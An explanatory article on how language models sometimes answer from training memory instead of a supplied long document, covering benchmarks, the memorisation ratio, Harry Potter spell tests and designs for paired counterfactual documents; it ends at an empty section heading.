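# When language models answer from memory instead of the supplied document: parametric override in long-context retrieval

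## What does it mean for a model to answer from memory instead of the document?

People use large language models to answer questions about texts they supply, such as contracts, manuals, lab reports and search results. Sometimes the answer contradicts the text because the model has used information from its training instead.

A student uploads a physics handout of a few hundred pages and asks what value it gives for the speed of light. On one page, the handout gives 2.3 × 10^8 metres per second, perhaps because of a misprint or because the teacher changed it for an exercise. The model replies 299,792,458 metres per second. This is the correct speed of light, but it is the wrong answer because the student asked for the value in the handout.

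Recent models rarely answer from memory when the prompt is very short. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a single sentence contradicting the model's memory before a question, and most of the five models tested followed that sentence almost every time. The handout example differs because the prompt runs to a few hundred pages and the handout's number conflicts with a very well-known one.

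### Two sources for one fact

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the tokens in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs. Training stores facts in the weights because they help with prediction, and nobody enters them by hand. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of Hungary is", which a model will probably continue with "Budapest". The facts held in the weights, which are available without any document, are the model's parametric memory.

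The handout, by contrast, reaches the model as part of the prompt. The text in the prompt, whether it comes from documents, search results or the output of other software, is called the context. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. *Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2025) lists windows of 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, enough to hold a long novel. Putting the handout in the window does not change the weights, so two values for the speed of light can affect the model's reply: the one in the handout and the one learned from many physics texts during pretraining.

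*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), names two main reasons a model's memory and a document can differ. The world changes after training while the model's weights do not, and some documents contain misinformation, which an attacker may have planted. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example of outdated memory. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model whose training ended before that match has the wrong champion in its weights, and a line in the prompt can supply the right one. The user wants the model to follow the document in that case, but probably not when the document contains planted misinformation. The handout example fits neither case, because the student's question was not about the true speed of light and the correct reply is a false number. *Task Matters*, by Sun, Bai and Dredze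 (2025), makes the general point that the right reply depends on whether the task calls for the context, memory, or both.

A context-memory conflict occurs when the supplied text contradicts the model's parametric memory. Xu and colleagues distinguish it from inter-context conflict, in which the supplied documents contradict one another, and intra-memory conflict, in which a model gives different answers to the same question when the wording changes.

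### What the model can reply

The student's question allows five kinds of reply.

| Reply about the handout's value | Kind |
|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10^8 m/s | Document answer |
| 299,792,458 m/s | Memory answer |
| 1.7 × 10^8 m/s | Neither |
| The handout gives no value. | Refusal |
| The handout gives 2.3 × 10^8 m/s, but the accepted value is 299,792,458 m/s. | Report of the disagreement |

Most experiments sort replies more coarsely. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced every occurrence of that answer with a different one. They then scored each reply as the original answer, the substitute or "other". In the edited passage of their opening example, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answers "Germany" when asked whom the US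 fought in the First World War. A text edited to contradict what the model learned in training is called a counterfactual document.

The "other" category, for replies that matched neither the model's memory nor the document, includes some replies that were scored wrongly. In a manual check of 40 "other" replies from swaps between answers of the same type, such as one country for another, nearly half were made up. But eight were memory or document answers in slightly different words ("Amsterdam" where the passage had "New Amsterdam"), which the strict string matching had missed.

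Refusals should be treated separately, because whether a refusal is correct depends on the document. If the handout gave no value for the speed of light, "the handout gives no value" would be the best reply. Here the handout does give one, so that reply is a failure, though a less dangerous one than a confident wrong number. *LooGLE* (2023), an early benchmark for long documents, has a separate error class for a model that declines to answer because it has found no relevant text.

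The reply that reports the disagreement is arguably the most useful of the five, because it answers the question and warns the student about the number. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* that models should aim to do something similar by noticing the conflict, pinpointing where it lies, and giving both answers so that the user can choose. The model they mainly tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was poor at this. When given short passages and explicitly asked for one answer from the passage and one from its own knowledge, it got both right 3% of the time with a plain prompt and 57% with the best prompt the researchers devised. That model is several generations old, and the figures mainly show that a model that can answer questions does not automatically have this skill.

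Replies that hedge or mention both values are also hard to classify. Jeripity Venkata scored each reply as following the context, keeping the trained answer, or neither, then reran the analysis twice, once counting every "neither" as a memory answer and once counting every "neither" as a document answer. The main trend, that models hold on to famous facts more than to obscure ones, held in both reruns. Most studies need this kind of check because the way these replies are counted can change the result.

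### Fallback, override and invention

Suppose the student does get 299,792,458. The model may have failed to find the page with the speed of light on it and filled the gap from memory, which is a fallback. Or it may have found the page and still given the remembered value, which is an override. The student sees the same reply in both cases. Pasting in only the relevant page should fix a fallback but may not fix an override.

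Language models don't always use the relevant passages they find. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes could locate the crucial information in the context even when the model didn't use it properly in its reply. The paper calls this "know but don't tell". In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) makes the same distinction from behaviour alone. A model may miss evidence that is present, or it may cite the relevant text and still not turn it into the answer.

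The best-known test of long-document reading, the needle test, measures only whether a model can find a fact. The tester hides one fact (the needle) in a long stretch of irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks the model for it. Fu and colleagues explain that the needle is deliberately made up so that the model's memory doesn't affect the result. This isolates search, but it also means the weights contain no competing answer that could override the text. A model could therefore find every needle at every depth and still give the student the wrong number from memory.

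A model can locate the right page and still answer wrongly for reasons other than override. *VELD-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions about long documents, includes an analysis of two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in cases where a search step had retrieved all the necessary pages along with others. The models scored 20 to 26 points lower than when they received only the necessary pages. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The paper attributes this to interference from the surrounding material, which need not involve memory. Taking a number from the wrong row of a table, for example, is a misreading. An error counts as an override only if there is some sign that the model located the passage and the wrong value matches its memory answer. The direct way to learn the memory answer, also called the closed-book answer, is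 to ask the model the same question without the document.

A model invents an answer when the answer is neither in the document nor something the model learned as a fact. For example, Longpre and colleagues edited a passage so that "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile". The true translation is "The Crazy Chicken", but the model answered "the oiled bird". The usual word for this is hallucination, but this section uses "invention" because the literature uses "hallucination" loosely. Longpre and colleagues also apply it to repeating memorised answers. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, separates hallucinations from knowledge conflicts, but defines hallucinations as outputs that deviate from real-world facts or from the given input. An answer from memory can fit that definition, because it can deviate from the input while being true of the world.

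In one recent test, very few wrong answers were memory answers. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics, replaced the names and numbers with fictitious ones, and asked nine models the same questions about both versions. When a model got a reasoning question wrong on the fictitious version, its answer matched the real-world fact only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 2.0%.

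This is good evidence that models don't routinely ignore the text and recite from memory. It is weaker evidence about the handout, because the texts were about a page long and, with every name replaced, little in the question pointed back to the remembered fact. A passage about a fictitious space agency does not bring up the dates of the Apollo programme the way the words "speed of light" bring up 299,792,458. The experiment also included questions that the document could not answer, which the models should have refused. They seemed slightly more inclined to answer these anyway when the document was about real things. Tighidet and colleagues attribute this to a "memorized fallback", though they report that the difference was not statistically significant.

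### When memory and document agree

If we correct the misprint so that the handout also has 299,792,458, the model gives the same reply as before, and this time it is right. A reader can't tell from the reply whether the model found the page.

Most documents agree with what the model learned in training about well-known matters, so an ordinary accuracy score on them combines two abilities, reading and remembering. Xia illustrates the problem with two imaginary systems that both score 0.60 when they have the document. Without it, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so having the document adds 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's.

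Tighidet and colleagues found a real but milder case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of their questions correctly on the genuine Wikipedia texts and 92.3% on the fictitious versions, although the tasks had the same structure. Testing it on the genuine texts alone would not have shown that familiarity was helping.

Users who test the model on familiar material gain confidence in it, but that confidence is misplaced for the documents where reading matters most, such as those with a revised figure, an unusual clause or a deliberate change.

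### The memorisation ratio

To put a number on the failure, Longpre and colleagues defined the memorisation ratio. Let p_o be the share of replies that give the original (memory) answer after the edit, and p_s the share that give the substitute (document) answer. Then

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

If a model answers questions about counterfactual documents 30 times from memory and 70 times from the document, the ratio is 30 / (30 + 70) = 0.30. The ratio counts only answers that clearly came from one or the other, so it is zero if they all came from the document and one if they all came from memory.

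The formula counts only replies with a "clear winner", so it leaves out those that match neither source. Adding 100 inventions, misreadings and refusals to the example leaves the ratio at 0.30, although memory answers fall to 15% of all replies and document answers to 35%. Reported alone, a low ratio can therefore suggest that a model follows the document even when many of its replies match neither source. Partly for this reason, Longpre and colleagues also report the share of "other" replies, which was often large in their experiments. Fu and colleagues likewise count only the replies that match one of the two sources.

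A low ratio can also mean that the model had no answer in memory. Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the unedited passage in front of it, which is a sensible filter, but a model can pass it by reading the passage. Fouilhé and colleagues gave a set of small, older models prompts that named a false author for a book, and the models hardly ever answered with the true one. When the false statement was removed and the models were asked for the author, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights got none right, so their failure to name the true author earlier doesn't show that they were following the prompt over memory.

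## How can a test tell reading from remembering?

A test can tell reading from remembering only when the document and the model's memory lead to different answers. The usual tests of long-document reading don't meet this condition. Recent models score almost perfectly on the needle-in-a-haystack test, according to Chroma's *Context Rot*, an evaluation of 18 models. But the needle is typically something like a random passcode, so the model's memory contains no conflicting answer.

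A correct answer to a question about a famous text, such as a Harry Potter novel, doesn't show whether the model read the answer or remembered it, because the answer in memory is the same as the answer in the text.

### The Harry Potter spells

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a context window of 1 million tokens. In the Hacker News thread *Claude Opus 4.6* (HellsMaddy, 2026), a user called ck_one reported testing it on the Harry Potter books. All seven novels come to about 1.75 million tokens, so ck_one supplied the first four, about 733,000 tokens, and asked for every spell. The model found 49 of the 50 officially documented ones.

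Other users objected that many websites list the spells, so the lists are almost certainly in the training data, and the novels probably are too. The model could therefore have answered without using the prompt. To check, they proposed asking the same question without the books, and replacing the spell names in the books with made-up ones.

Several people ran the closed-book check. When ck_one asked Opus 4.6 without supplying the books, it missed about 13 spells (about 15, according to another of ck_one's messages). A second user got 42 spells. A third told the model that there were exactly 50 and got a list of 50, and a fourth, who didn't mention limiting the list to the first four books, got 130. Nobody in the thread seems to have compared the longer lists with ck_one's 50, so these numbers are mostly list lengths, not scores. The list of 50 came with a warning that some entries might come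 from the films or a later book. Still, ck_one's run suggests that memory alone could supply about 35 of the 49. The other 14 or so may have come from the text, or from memory with the text as a prompt.

The one miss was "Slugulus Eructo", a spell that makes its target vomit slugs. A user called zamadatix searched the seven novels and found neither word. The scene describes a jet of green light and the slugs but never names the spell. A model answering from memory could have included the name, since fan websites list it, but the closed-book list of 50 also lacks it. The omission is therefore no evidence of either reading or remembering.

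Good evidence supports the suspicion that models have memorised the novels themselves. *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book* (Understanding AI, 2025) reports on a study in which the researchers had expected one or two percent. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then extracted thousands of nearly verbatim words of the same book from all four commercial models they tested. The longest unbroken passage was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1.

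Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of the book in total, and GPT-4.1 only 4%, according to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word for word*. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure doesn't show that it hadn't memorised the book. The high figures don't carry over to every famous novel. Ahmed and colleagues extracted only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words, from Grok 3.

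The AI Fire newsletter post *Stop Trusting AI With Your Data. It Doesn't Read, It PRETENDS* describes a test in which researchers gave several models all seven Harry Potter books. Claude returned 407 mentions of 82 different spells. The researchers then added two invented spells to the story: Fumbus, which makes its target float an inch off the ground, and Driplo, which makes rain fall on one person. None of the models listed either spell.

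This account is second-hand, and no first-hand report has turned up. The post doesn't say who ran the test or which exact model versions were used, and it credits its pictures to "YouTube" and "Hacker News". The seven books total 1.75 million tokens, too many for a window of 1 million, and the post doesn't explain how the models received them. The pages with the new spells may therefore never have reached some of the models.

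Even if the story is accurate, leaving out a new item is not the same as giving a remembered answer in its place, and no remembered answer competes with Fumbus. A model might omit it because it recited a remembered list, because it read the books but overlooked one sentence in a million words, or because it took "spells" to mean the official ones. To tell these apart, the testers would have needed to know how often the models also missed real spells that occur only once.

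A better example of a memory answer is an anecdote from HellsMaddy's thread. A user encoded a translation of the Babylonian complaint letter to the merchant Ea-nasir and asked an AI to decode it. The model recognised the letter but returned the most popular translation instead of the one in the prompt. Its reply contained words that weren't in the supplied text, a kind of evidence that an omission can't provide.

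### Asking without the document

The control that takes the least work is a closed-book run, in which the model answers questions without the documents. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models this way on questions from three standard datasets. GPT-4o gave exactly the right answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, which require combining facts from Wikipedia articles. It scored 69% with the documents, so memory could in principle account for more than half of that score. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions depend more on their documents, it scored 27% without them and 51% with them.

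The share of its score that a model can get without the passage differs a lot between datasets, even for one small model. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored Qwen3-4B by how many words its answers shared with the reference answers. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored 15.1 without the passage and 71.1 with it. On ROPES, another reading dataset, it scored 35.6 without the passage and 57.1 with it.

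A closed-book run identifies the questions that can't count as evidence of reading. It doesn't show that the model used its memory when the document was there. The model may still have read the answer, as a person may look up a phone number they already know. A right answer may also be a guess, especially when the question offers two alternatives.

A model may have an answer in memory even if it gets the closed-book question wrong. Commenters in the spells thread pointed out that a model asked for a long list may stop early, and that including four novels in the prompt could bring out remembered material that the question alone does not. This matters less for a single value such as the speed of light, because the question itself contains the cue. For lists and obscure details, testers should ask several times, with different wordings, before concluding that the model has no answer in memory.

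### Replacing the names

In *LV-Eval*, Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024) tried the commenters' other proposal on a large scale. Their benchmark has texts of five lengths, from 16,000 to 256,000 words, with the same questions at each length. For six of its eleven datasets, annotators picked keywords and phrases in each question and answer and replaced them with substitutes, both there and throughout the text. They then checked the text for contradictions. The guidelines ruled out synonyms as substitutes and favoured replacing words that have no synonyms, since an overlooked synonym would leave the old fact in the text.

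The replacements removed much of what the models could answer from memory. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, Yi-6B-200k's closed-book score fell from 16.1 to 6.1 out of 100, and ChatGLM3-6B-32k's fell from 12.2 to 5.0.

Yuan and colleagues ran a needle test with a single planted fact, both in its original form and with the keywords replaced. LongChat-7B-32k and ChatGLM3-6B-32k both have context windows of about 32,000 tokens, and the researchers cut the middle out of any text that was too long.

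| Length of text (words) | LongChat, original | LongChat, replaced | ChatGLM3, original | ChatGLM3, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.5 | 42.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 32,000 | 71.4 | 29.8 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| 64,000 | 64.0 | 11.1 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 128,000 | 64.3 | 8.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 256,000 | 85.8 | 7.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

At 256,000 words, a model with this window sees at most about an eighth of the text, so a model that only reads should score about 12.5. ChatGLM3 scored 13. LongChat scored 85.8 on the original version, which it cannot have done by reading, and 7 after the keywords were changed. Judged on the original version alone, LongChat would have seemed by far the better reader of very long texts. These are small models from 2023, but the flaw is in the test and would make a current model's results misleading too.

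LongChat also lost 23 points at 16,000 words, where the whole text probably fit in its context window. Part of that loss may be override. Yuan and colleagues mention cases in which a model identifies the altered text as factually wrong and gives the common-sense answer, despite instructions to use only the text. They treat this as a failure to follow instructions. Anyone studying context-memory conflict should count those replies separately, because they are cases of override and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish them from misreadings.

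A replacement conflicts more with the model's memory when the question stays the same. If the tester renames everything, as in *MemoReason*, the model remembers little that conflicts with the document. To measure override, the tester has to leave "speed of light" in the question and change only the number. The spells work the same way. If the books call the disarming charm "Velorna" throughout and a model still lists "Expelliarmus", that name must come from memory because the supplied text doesn't contain it.

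Changing the names doesn't remove everything the model has memorised. One commenter in HellsMaddy's thread noted that a model could still remember where in the story each spell occurs, and another suggested shuffling the chapters as well. Nonsense names may also stand out from ordinary prose, which would make them easier to find than the original ones.

### New, obscure and invented texts

Several users wanted to avoid the problem by testing on a text that no model could have seen, such as an unpublished manuscript. A text written after a model's training ended is the closest substitute, but new texts repeat old facts, as Fang and colleagues point out. Most developers also don't disclose their training data, so an outsider can rarely be sure that a text is new to the model. Such a test doesn't stay useful for long either, because the next model may have trained on the text.

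Models can often answer questions about an obscure subject without reading the supplied document. *Doctor Fry's test*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes asking several models about the life of a little-known man named Fry, whose biography the writer had read. The models answered remarkably well from scattered facts online, so the writer had to ask instead about the biographer's own descriptions, such as those of Fry's cricketing. The same approach helps with any well-documented subject. For example, "How does this author describe the experiment?" is harder to answer from memory than "What did the experiment find?"

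An easier way to get unseen material is to add invented facts to a long fictional text, as one group of researchers did with Balzac. If a model correctly reports an invented fact that is too odd to guess, it must have got it from the text. Zhong and colleagues go further and write whole passages about fictional entities.

Unseen texts and invented additions are good tests of whether a model can read a long document. Like a passcode, they can't measure override, because the model has no remembered answer to give instead of the document's.

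### Rewriting the evidence: LastingBench

*LastingBench* is an attempt to repair existing datasets by turning their documents into counterfactual ones. Fang and colleagues applied it to four question sets with documents averaging 5,000 to 60,000 tokens or words (they don't give the unit). The procedure first looks for questions that a model may be answering from memory, which they call leakage. It flags a question if any of these holds:

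- The model answers correctly without the documents.
- The model has the documents but gets a reworded version of the question wrong.
- The model has the documents and gives the original answer to a question that now contradicts the original one.

Only the check without documents isolates memory. A model can get a reworded question wrong for many reasons, and rewording moved scores in both directions. On 2WikiMQA, another set based on Wikipedia, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50%, but Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%. Results on the contradictory questions are also ambiguous, because the original answer is still in the documents and a model that misses the changed word in the question would give it too. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of these questions, GPT-4o to 18% and DeepSeek-V3 to 13%. With DeepSeek-R1 as the detecting model, the three checks together flagged between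 61% (MuSiQue) and 81% (2WikiMQA) of the questions, which probably overstates how much the model answers from memory.

A strong reasoning model answers a reworded version of each flagged question step by step. The procedure then searches for the relevant passages, using the question, answer and reasoning as the query, and checks that the model can answer from those passages alone. If it can't, the search starts again. Next, a model invents a plausible false answer and rewrites the supporting sentences to fit it, changing as little else as possible. It does this several times, producing several rewrites to choose from.

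Fang and colleagues choose by conditional perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a question q the probabilities p_1 to p_n, each based on the tokens before it, then

PPL(q) = exp(−(ln p_1 + … + ln p_n) / n)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing blindly among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Conditional perplexity is the same quantity with some other text placed before the question. The score for a rewritten passage C is

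CPPL = PPL(q) − PPL(q | C)

and the rewrite with the highest score goes into the document.

The formula scores each rewrite by how much it lowers the question's perplexity, so a passage scores high when it leads naturally to the question's wording. Fang and colleagues use the score to pick the rewrite that most surprises the model, and they interpret a high score as a strong contradiction of what the model learned. But suppose the question has a perplexity of 30 on its own, 12 after rewrite A and 20 after rewrite B. Then A scores 18 and B scores 10, although the question is less surprising after A than after B. The new answer affects the score only as part of the passage. A more direct measure of surprise would be the perplexity of the new answer given only the question.

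The rewritten documents nevertheless lowered most scores. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after.

| Model | 2WikiMQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiFieldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 → 45 | 60 → 41 | 23 → 33 | 41 → 36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 → 58 | 65 → 43 | 34 → 36 | 35 → 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 → 57 | 64 → 43 | 28 → 33 | 40 → 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83 → 53 | 64 → 41 | 35 → 35 | 42 → 31 |
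| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 → 59 | 54 → 48 | 29 → 32 | 27 → 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 → 56 | 46 → 31 | 11 → 12 | 39 → 37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67 → 55 | 68 → 45 | 42 → 37 | 49 → 38 |
| GPT-4o | 72 → 55 | 69 → 45 | 51 → 39 | 46 → 40 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 → 53 | 60 → 33 | 36 → 29 | 34 → 30 |
| Phi-4 | 63 → 60 | 57 → 38 | 23 → 21 | 34 → 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 → 53 | 72 → 42 | 57 → 41 | 36 → 33 |

Every model's score fell on HotpotQA, where closed-book scores were high. Several models improved slightly on MuSiQue, where most could answer little from memory. GPT-4o had the best closed-book scores on all three datasets in that check, tying with Phi-4 on 2WikiMQA. Its scores fell on all four sets, while the small Llama 3.1 8B improved on three of the four. This is roughly what one would expect if memory had inflated the original scores.

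Still, a drop of 24 points doesn't mean that GPT-4o answered from memory 24% of the time. Memory may have supplied some of its correct answers before the documents were rewritten, and without that help it may have given a different wrong answer. Some rewrites may also be faulty. If another passage still supports the old answer, the documents contradict one another and the model has a reason not to give the new one. Counting the wrong replies that matched the original answer would help to separate these cases, but the published scores don't include that count.

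A comparison on HotpotQA suggests that rewriting at all matters more than choosing the rewrite carefully. When the rewriting model picked a random alternative answer, GPT-4o's score fell from 69% to 49%, compared with 45% under the full procedure. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71% to 50% with random answers and to 42% with the full procedure. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower with random answers (42%) than with selected ones (48%).

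### A needle test with paired documents

None of these controls is conclusive alone, but a tester can combine them by asking the same question about two copies of a document that differ in a single value. Length, position and wording are otherwise identical, so if the answer changes with the value, the document must have caused the change.

Zhong and colleagues use such pairs to test a system that converts a document into a small set of extra weights, so the model can answer without the text in its prompt. They replace one fact with a made-up value and report how often the model gives the right value for each document, how often it gets both members of a pair right, and how often it gives the other document's value. In a separate test, they use passages that contradict well-known facts, for example by moving a famous landmark, and count how often the answer matches the passage and how often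 it matches what the model had learned before.

The two probes fit together well in an ordinary long-document test. For the physics handout, it could go like this:

1. **Find the memory answer.** Ask for the speed of light without the handout, several times and in several wordings. Turn web search off. One user in the spells thread thought ChatGPT was reading his sheet music until he saw that it had read the title, "Ode to Joy", and was searching for an existing transcription. Keep only facts for which the model gives the same answer nearly every time.

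2. **Make the pair.** Print 3.0 × 10^8 metres per second in one copy and 2.3 × 10^8 in the other, so that both values have the same form. Change every place where the value occurs, as well as any result that depends on it, such as the time light takes to reach the Earth from the Sun. Otherwise the altered copy contradicts itself.

3. **Add an unfamiliar fact.** On the same page of both copies, print a value that the model can't know, such as the measured length of a particular laboratory bench. This is the ordinary needle, and it shows whether the model can find things on that page.

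4. **Ask about the document.** "What value does the handout give for the speed of light?" has one right answer for each copy. "What is the speed of light?" doesn't, because a model that replies with the true value may have understood the question perfectly well. Ask about the bench in a separate conversation so that one answer can't help with the other.

5. **Vary the length and the position.** Start with the single page, then put it near the beginning, middle and end of longer and longer handouts. A memory answer that appears only with the full handout suggests a fallback, while one that appears even with the single page suggests an override.

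6. **Sort the replies before adding them up.** Count document answers, memory answers, refusals, reports of the disagreement and everything else separately for each copy. Suppose that, over 100 different facts, a model gets 95 right in the copies with accepted values, 80 right in the altered copies, and 90 of the unfamiliar facts. It probably fails to find about 10 facts in each condition, and memory fills about half of those gaps when the document happens to agree with it. The altered copies have 10 more failures than search explains. If most of those are memory answers, they are likely overrides. This assumes that the two kinds of fact are equally easy to find, which is why they should share a page and a format.

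7. **Use many facts.** The planted-fact test in *LV-Eval* has only one question in each language, repeated at 200 positions for each length, so it measures position thoroughly but says little about facts in general. Small samples also hide rare failures. If 50 independent pairs produce no memory answers at all, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

8. **Draw new values for each round and keep them private.** A counterfactual document on the web can become training data like anything else. A later model might then answer 2.3 × 10^8 from memory, and the test would count that as reading.

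## Does the pull of memory grow as the document gets longer?

In the one experiment that tested this directly, models answered from memory more often as the prompt grew. Fu and colleagues gave two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a passage that contradicted their memory and surrounded it with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. The paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024. The experiment doesn't show why answers from memory became more frequent.

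### The I-WhoQA experiment

The questions come from WhoQA, a dataset about names that several people or things share, so each question has several passages with different answers. Fu and colleagues asked each model the same question in different wordings and kept it only if the model always gave the same answer from memory. They ended up with 300 questions for each model, and they called this dataset I-WhoQA.

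In their published example, Fu and colleagues asked Mistral for Wang Nan's occupation in five wordings, and it answered "table tennis player" each time. The matching passage is a biography of the table tennis player, who led the world rankings from 1999 to 2002, and the conflicting passage is about a speed skater of the same name. They put one passage or the other into the prompt and added irrelevant text, as in a needle test. Only the amount of irrelevant text differed between lengths, so any change in the answers must come from that.

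Both models followed the matching passages more often than the conflicting ones, by up to 10 points on Llama. When given conflicting passages, the models answered from memory more often as the prompt grew. This increase was clearest on Llama, which accepts longer prompts.

The conflict in the Wang Nan example is milder than the one in the physics handout. Both passages are true, since the skater and the table tennis player share only a name, and the question could refer to either. A model could read the skater's biography correctly and still answer about the more famous Wang Nan, which would be a poor guess about what the user wants but not a rejection of the text. The student's question, however, is explicitly about the handout.

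Excluding replies that match neither source could also make memory's share appear to rise. Suppose that with a short prompt a model gives 80 document answers, 10 memory answers and 10 other replies. Memory then accounts for 11% of the remaining replies. If a long prompt produces 50 document answers, 10 memory answers and 40 refusals or invented answers, memory's share is 17%, even though the number of memory answers hasn't changed. The models could also generate at most 32 tokens, which leaves little room to mention both people.

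### Does length cause fallback or override?

A long prompt makes the passage harder to find, so fallback alone could produce more memory answers, even if the model always followed the passages it found. Some simple algebra shows how. Let f be the share of questions for which the model finds the passage, o the share of those for which it gives the memory answer anyway (override), and g the share of memory answers among the questions for which it doesn't find the passage (fallback). The total share of memory answers is

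m = f × o + (1 − f) × g

Suppose that, at every prompt length, a model answers from memory 5% of the time when it finds the relevant passage and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it finds 98% of the passages in a short prompt, about 6% of its answers come from memory. If it finds only 80% in a long prompt, 14% do. The share of answers from memory more than doubles because the model misses more passages, even though it overrides the ones it finds at the same rate.

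Fu and colleagues' own data suggest that fallback contributes. They built another version of the test, I-WhoQA-irrelevant, in which the prompt contains nothing about the question, so there is no document answer to override. With short prompts, the models often drew a wrong answer from the irrelevant text. As the text got longer, they increasingly ignored it and gave the answer they remembered. In the formula, this means g rose with length. A model that missed the speed skater's biography would therefore be more likely to answer "table tennis player" when the prompt is long.

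To separate the two causes, an experimenter would need three measurements at each length:

- **How often the model finds the passage (f).** Ask for an unfamiliar fact at the same place in the text, like the length of the laboratory bench in the paired handouts.
- **How often it falls back on memory (g).** Delete the conflicting passage, leave the padding, and ask the original question.
- **How often it gives the memory answer overall (m).** Leave the conflicting passage in and count all the replies, including those that match neither source.

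The rate of override then follows from the formula:

o = (m − (1 − f) × g) / f

If f is 0.8, g is 0.5 and m is 0.3 in the long prompt, then o is 0.25. If o rises with length, the model is answering from memory more often even when it has found the passage. If o stays flat, length only makes the passage harder to find, and a better search would solve the problem. Like the test with paired handouts, the calculation assumes that familiar and unfamiliar facts are equally easy to find. It also assumes that g is the same whether the model missed the passage or the passage isn't there.

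Asking the model to quote the relevant sentence is useful, but it can only supplement other checks, not replace them. Asking for the quotation before the answer may change the answer, and asking afterwards may lead the model to search the document again.

### STRING: better retrieval, worse recall

If missed passages are the problem, making distant text easier to find is one remedy. Fu and colleagues tried this with STRING, which An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed for this purpose in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* STRING changes the position encoding, the part of a language model that represents how far apart two tokens are.

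An and colleagues argue that models handle large distances between tokens badly because those distances are rare in training. In a training text of L tokens, a distance of i tokens occurs L − i times, so a text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair 2,047 tokens apart. Many training texts are also shorter than the context window, which makes large distances rarer still. In SlimPajama, a widely used training corpus, distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5% of the total when the window was 2,048 tokens.

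STRING replaces the rare distances with common ones when the model is answering, without any retraining. An and colleagues illustrate it with a text of nine tokens. Measured from the last token, the distances to all nine, starting with the farthest, are

8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

STRING drops 8, 7 and 6 as too rare and moves the remaining values to the left, which gives

5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0

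It then adds a small constant to the six values it moved, so that only the nearest tokens keep the smallest distances. The start of the text is now at a distance that was common in the model's training. Across seven open models, this raised the average score on a four-needle test by 18 points.

Fu and colleagues applied STRING to the same two small models and tested them on two sets of HotpotQA questions. STRING improved scores on the set where the supplied paragraphs contained the answer and the model's memory didn't. It lowered scores on the set where the model had the right answer in memory and the paragraphs were related to the question but unhelpful. It also lowered scores on I-WhoQA-irrelevant. Fu and colleagues conclude that improving retrieval from the text interferes with the use of memory. The HotpotQA sets were small, with 200 questions each, except that Llama had only 93 in the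 set that depended on memory.

Fu and colleagues explain the result by saying that with STRING the models kept trying to get an answer from text that didn't contain one. The result doesn't show that the stored facts became less accessible. This is partly good for the student with the handout, because a model that relies more on the text should report the printed number more often. But if the handout gave no value for the speed of light, the same tendency could lead the model to answer with some other number from its pages.

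A similar trade-off may arise in training. In *Information Abundance Paradox* (2026), models trained on longer documents got better at answering from memory up to a point, then steadily worse. The proposed explanation is that a model has less need to store a fact in its weights when the training text already contains it. Fine-tuning with more relevant text helped when the text supplied at test time was supportive, but made the models less robust when it was missing or misleading. Training on longer texts may therefore produce models that rely less on memory, regardless of how the length of a single prompt affects their use of it.

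### A needle test that needs memory

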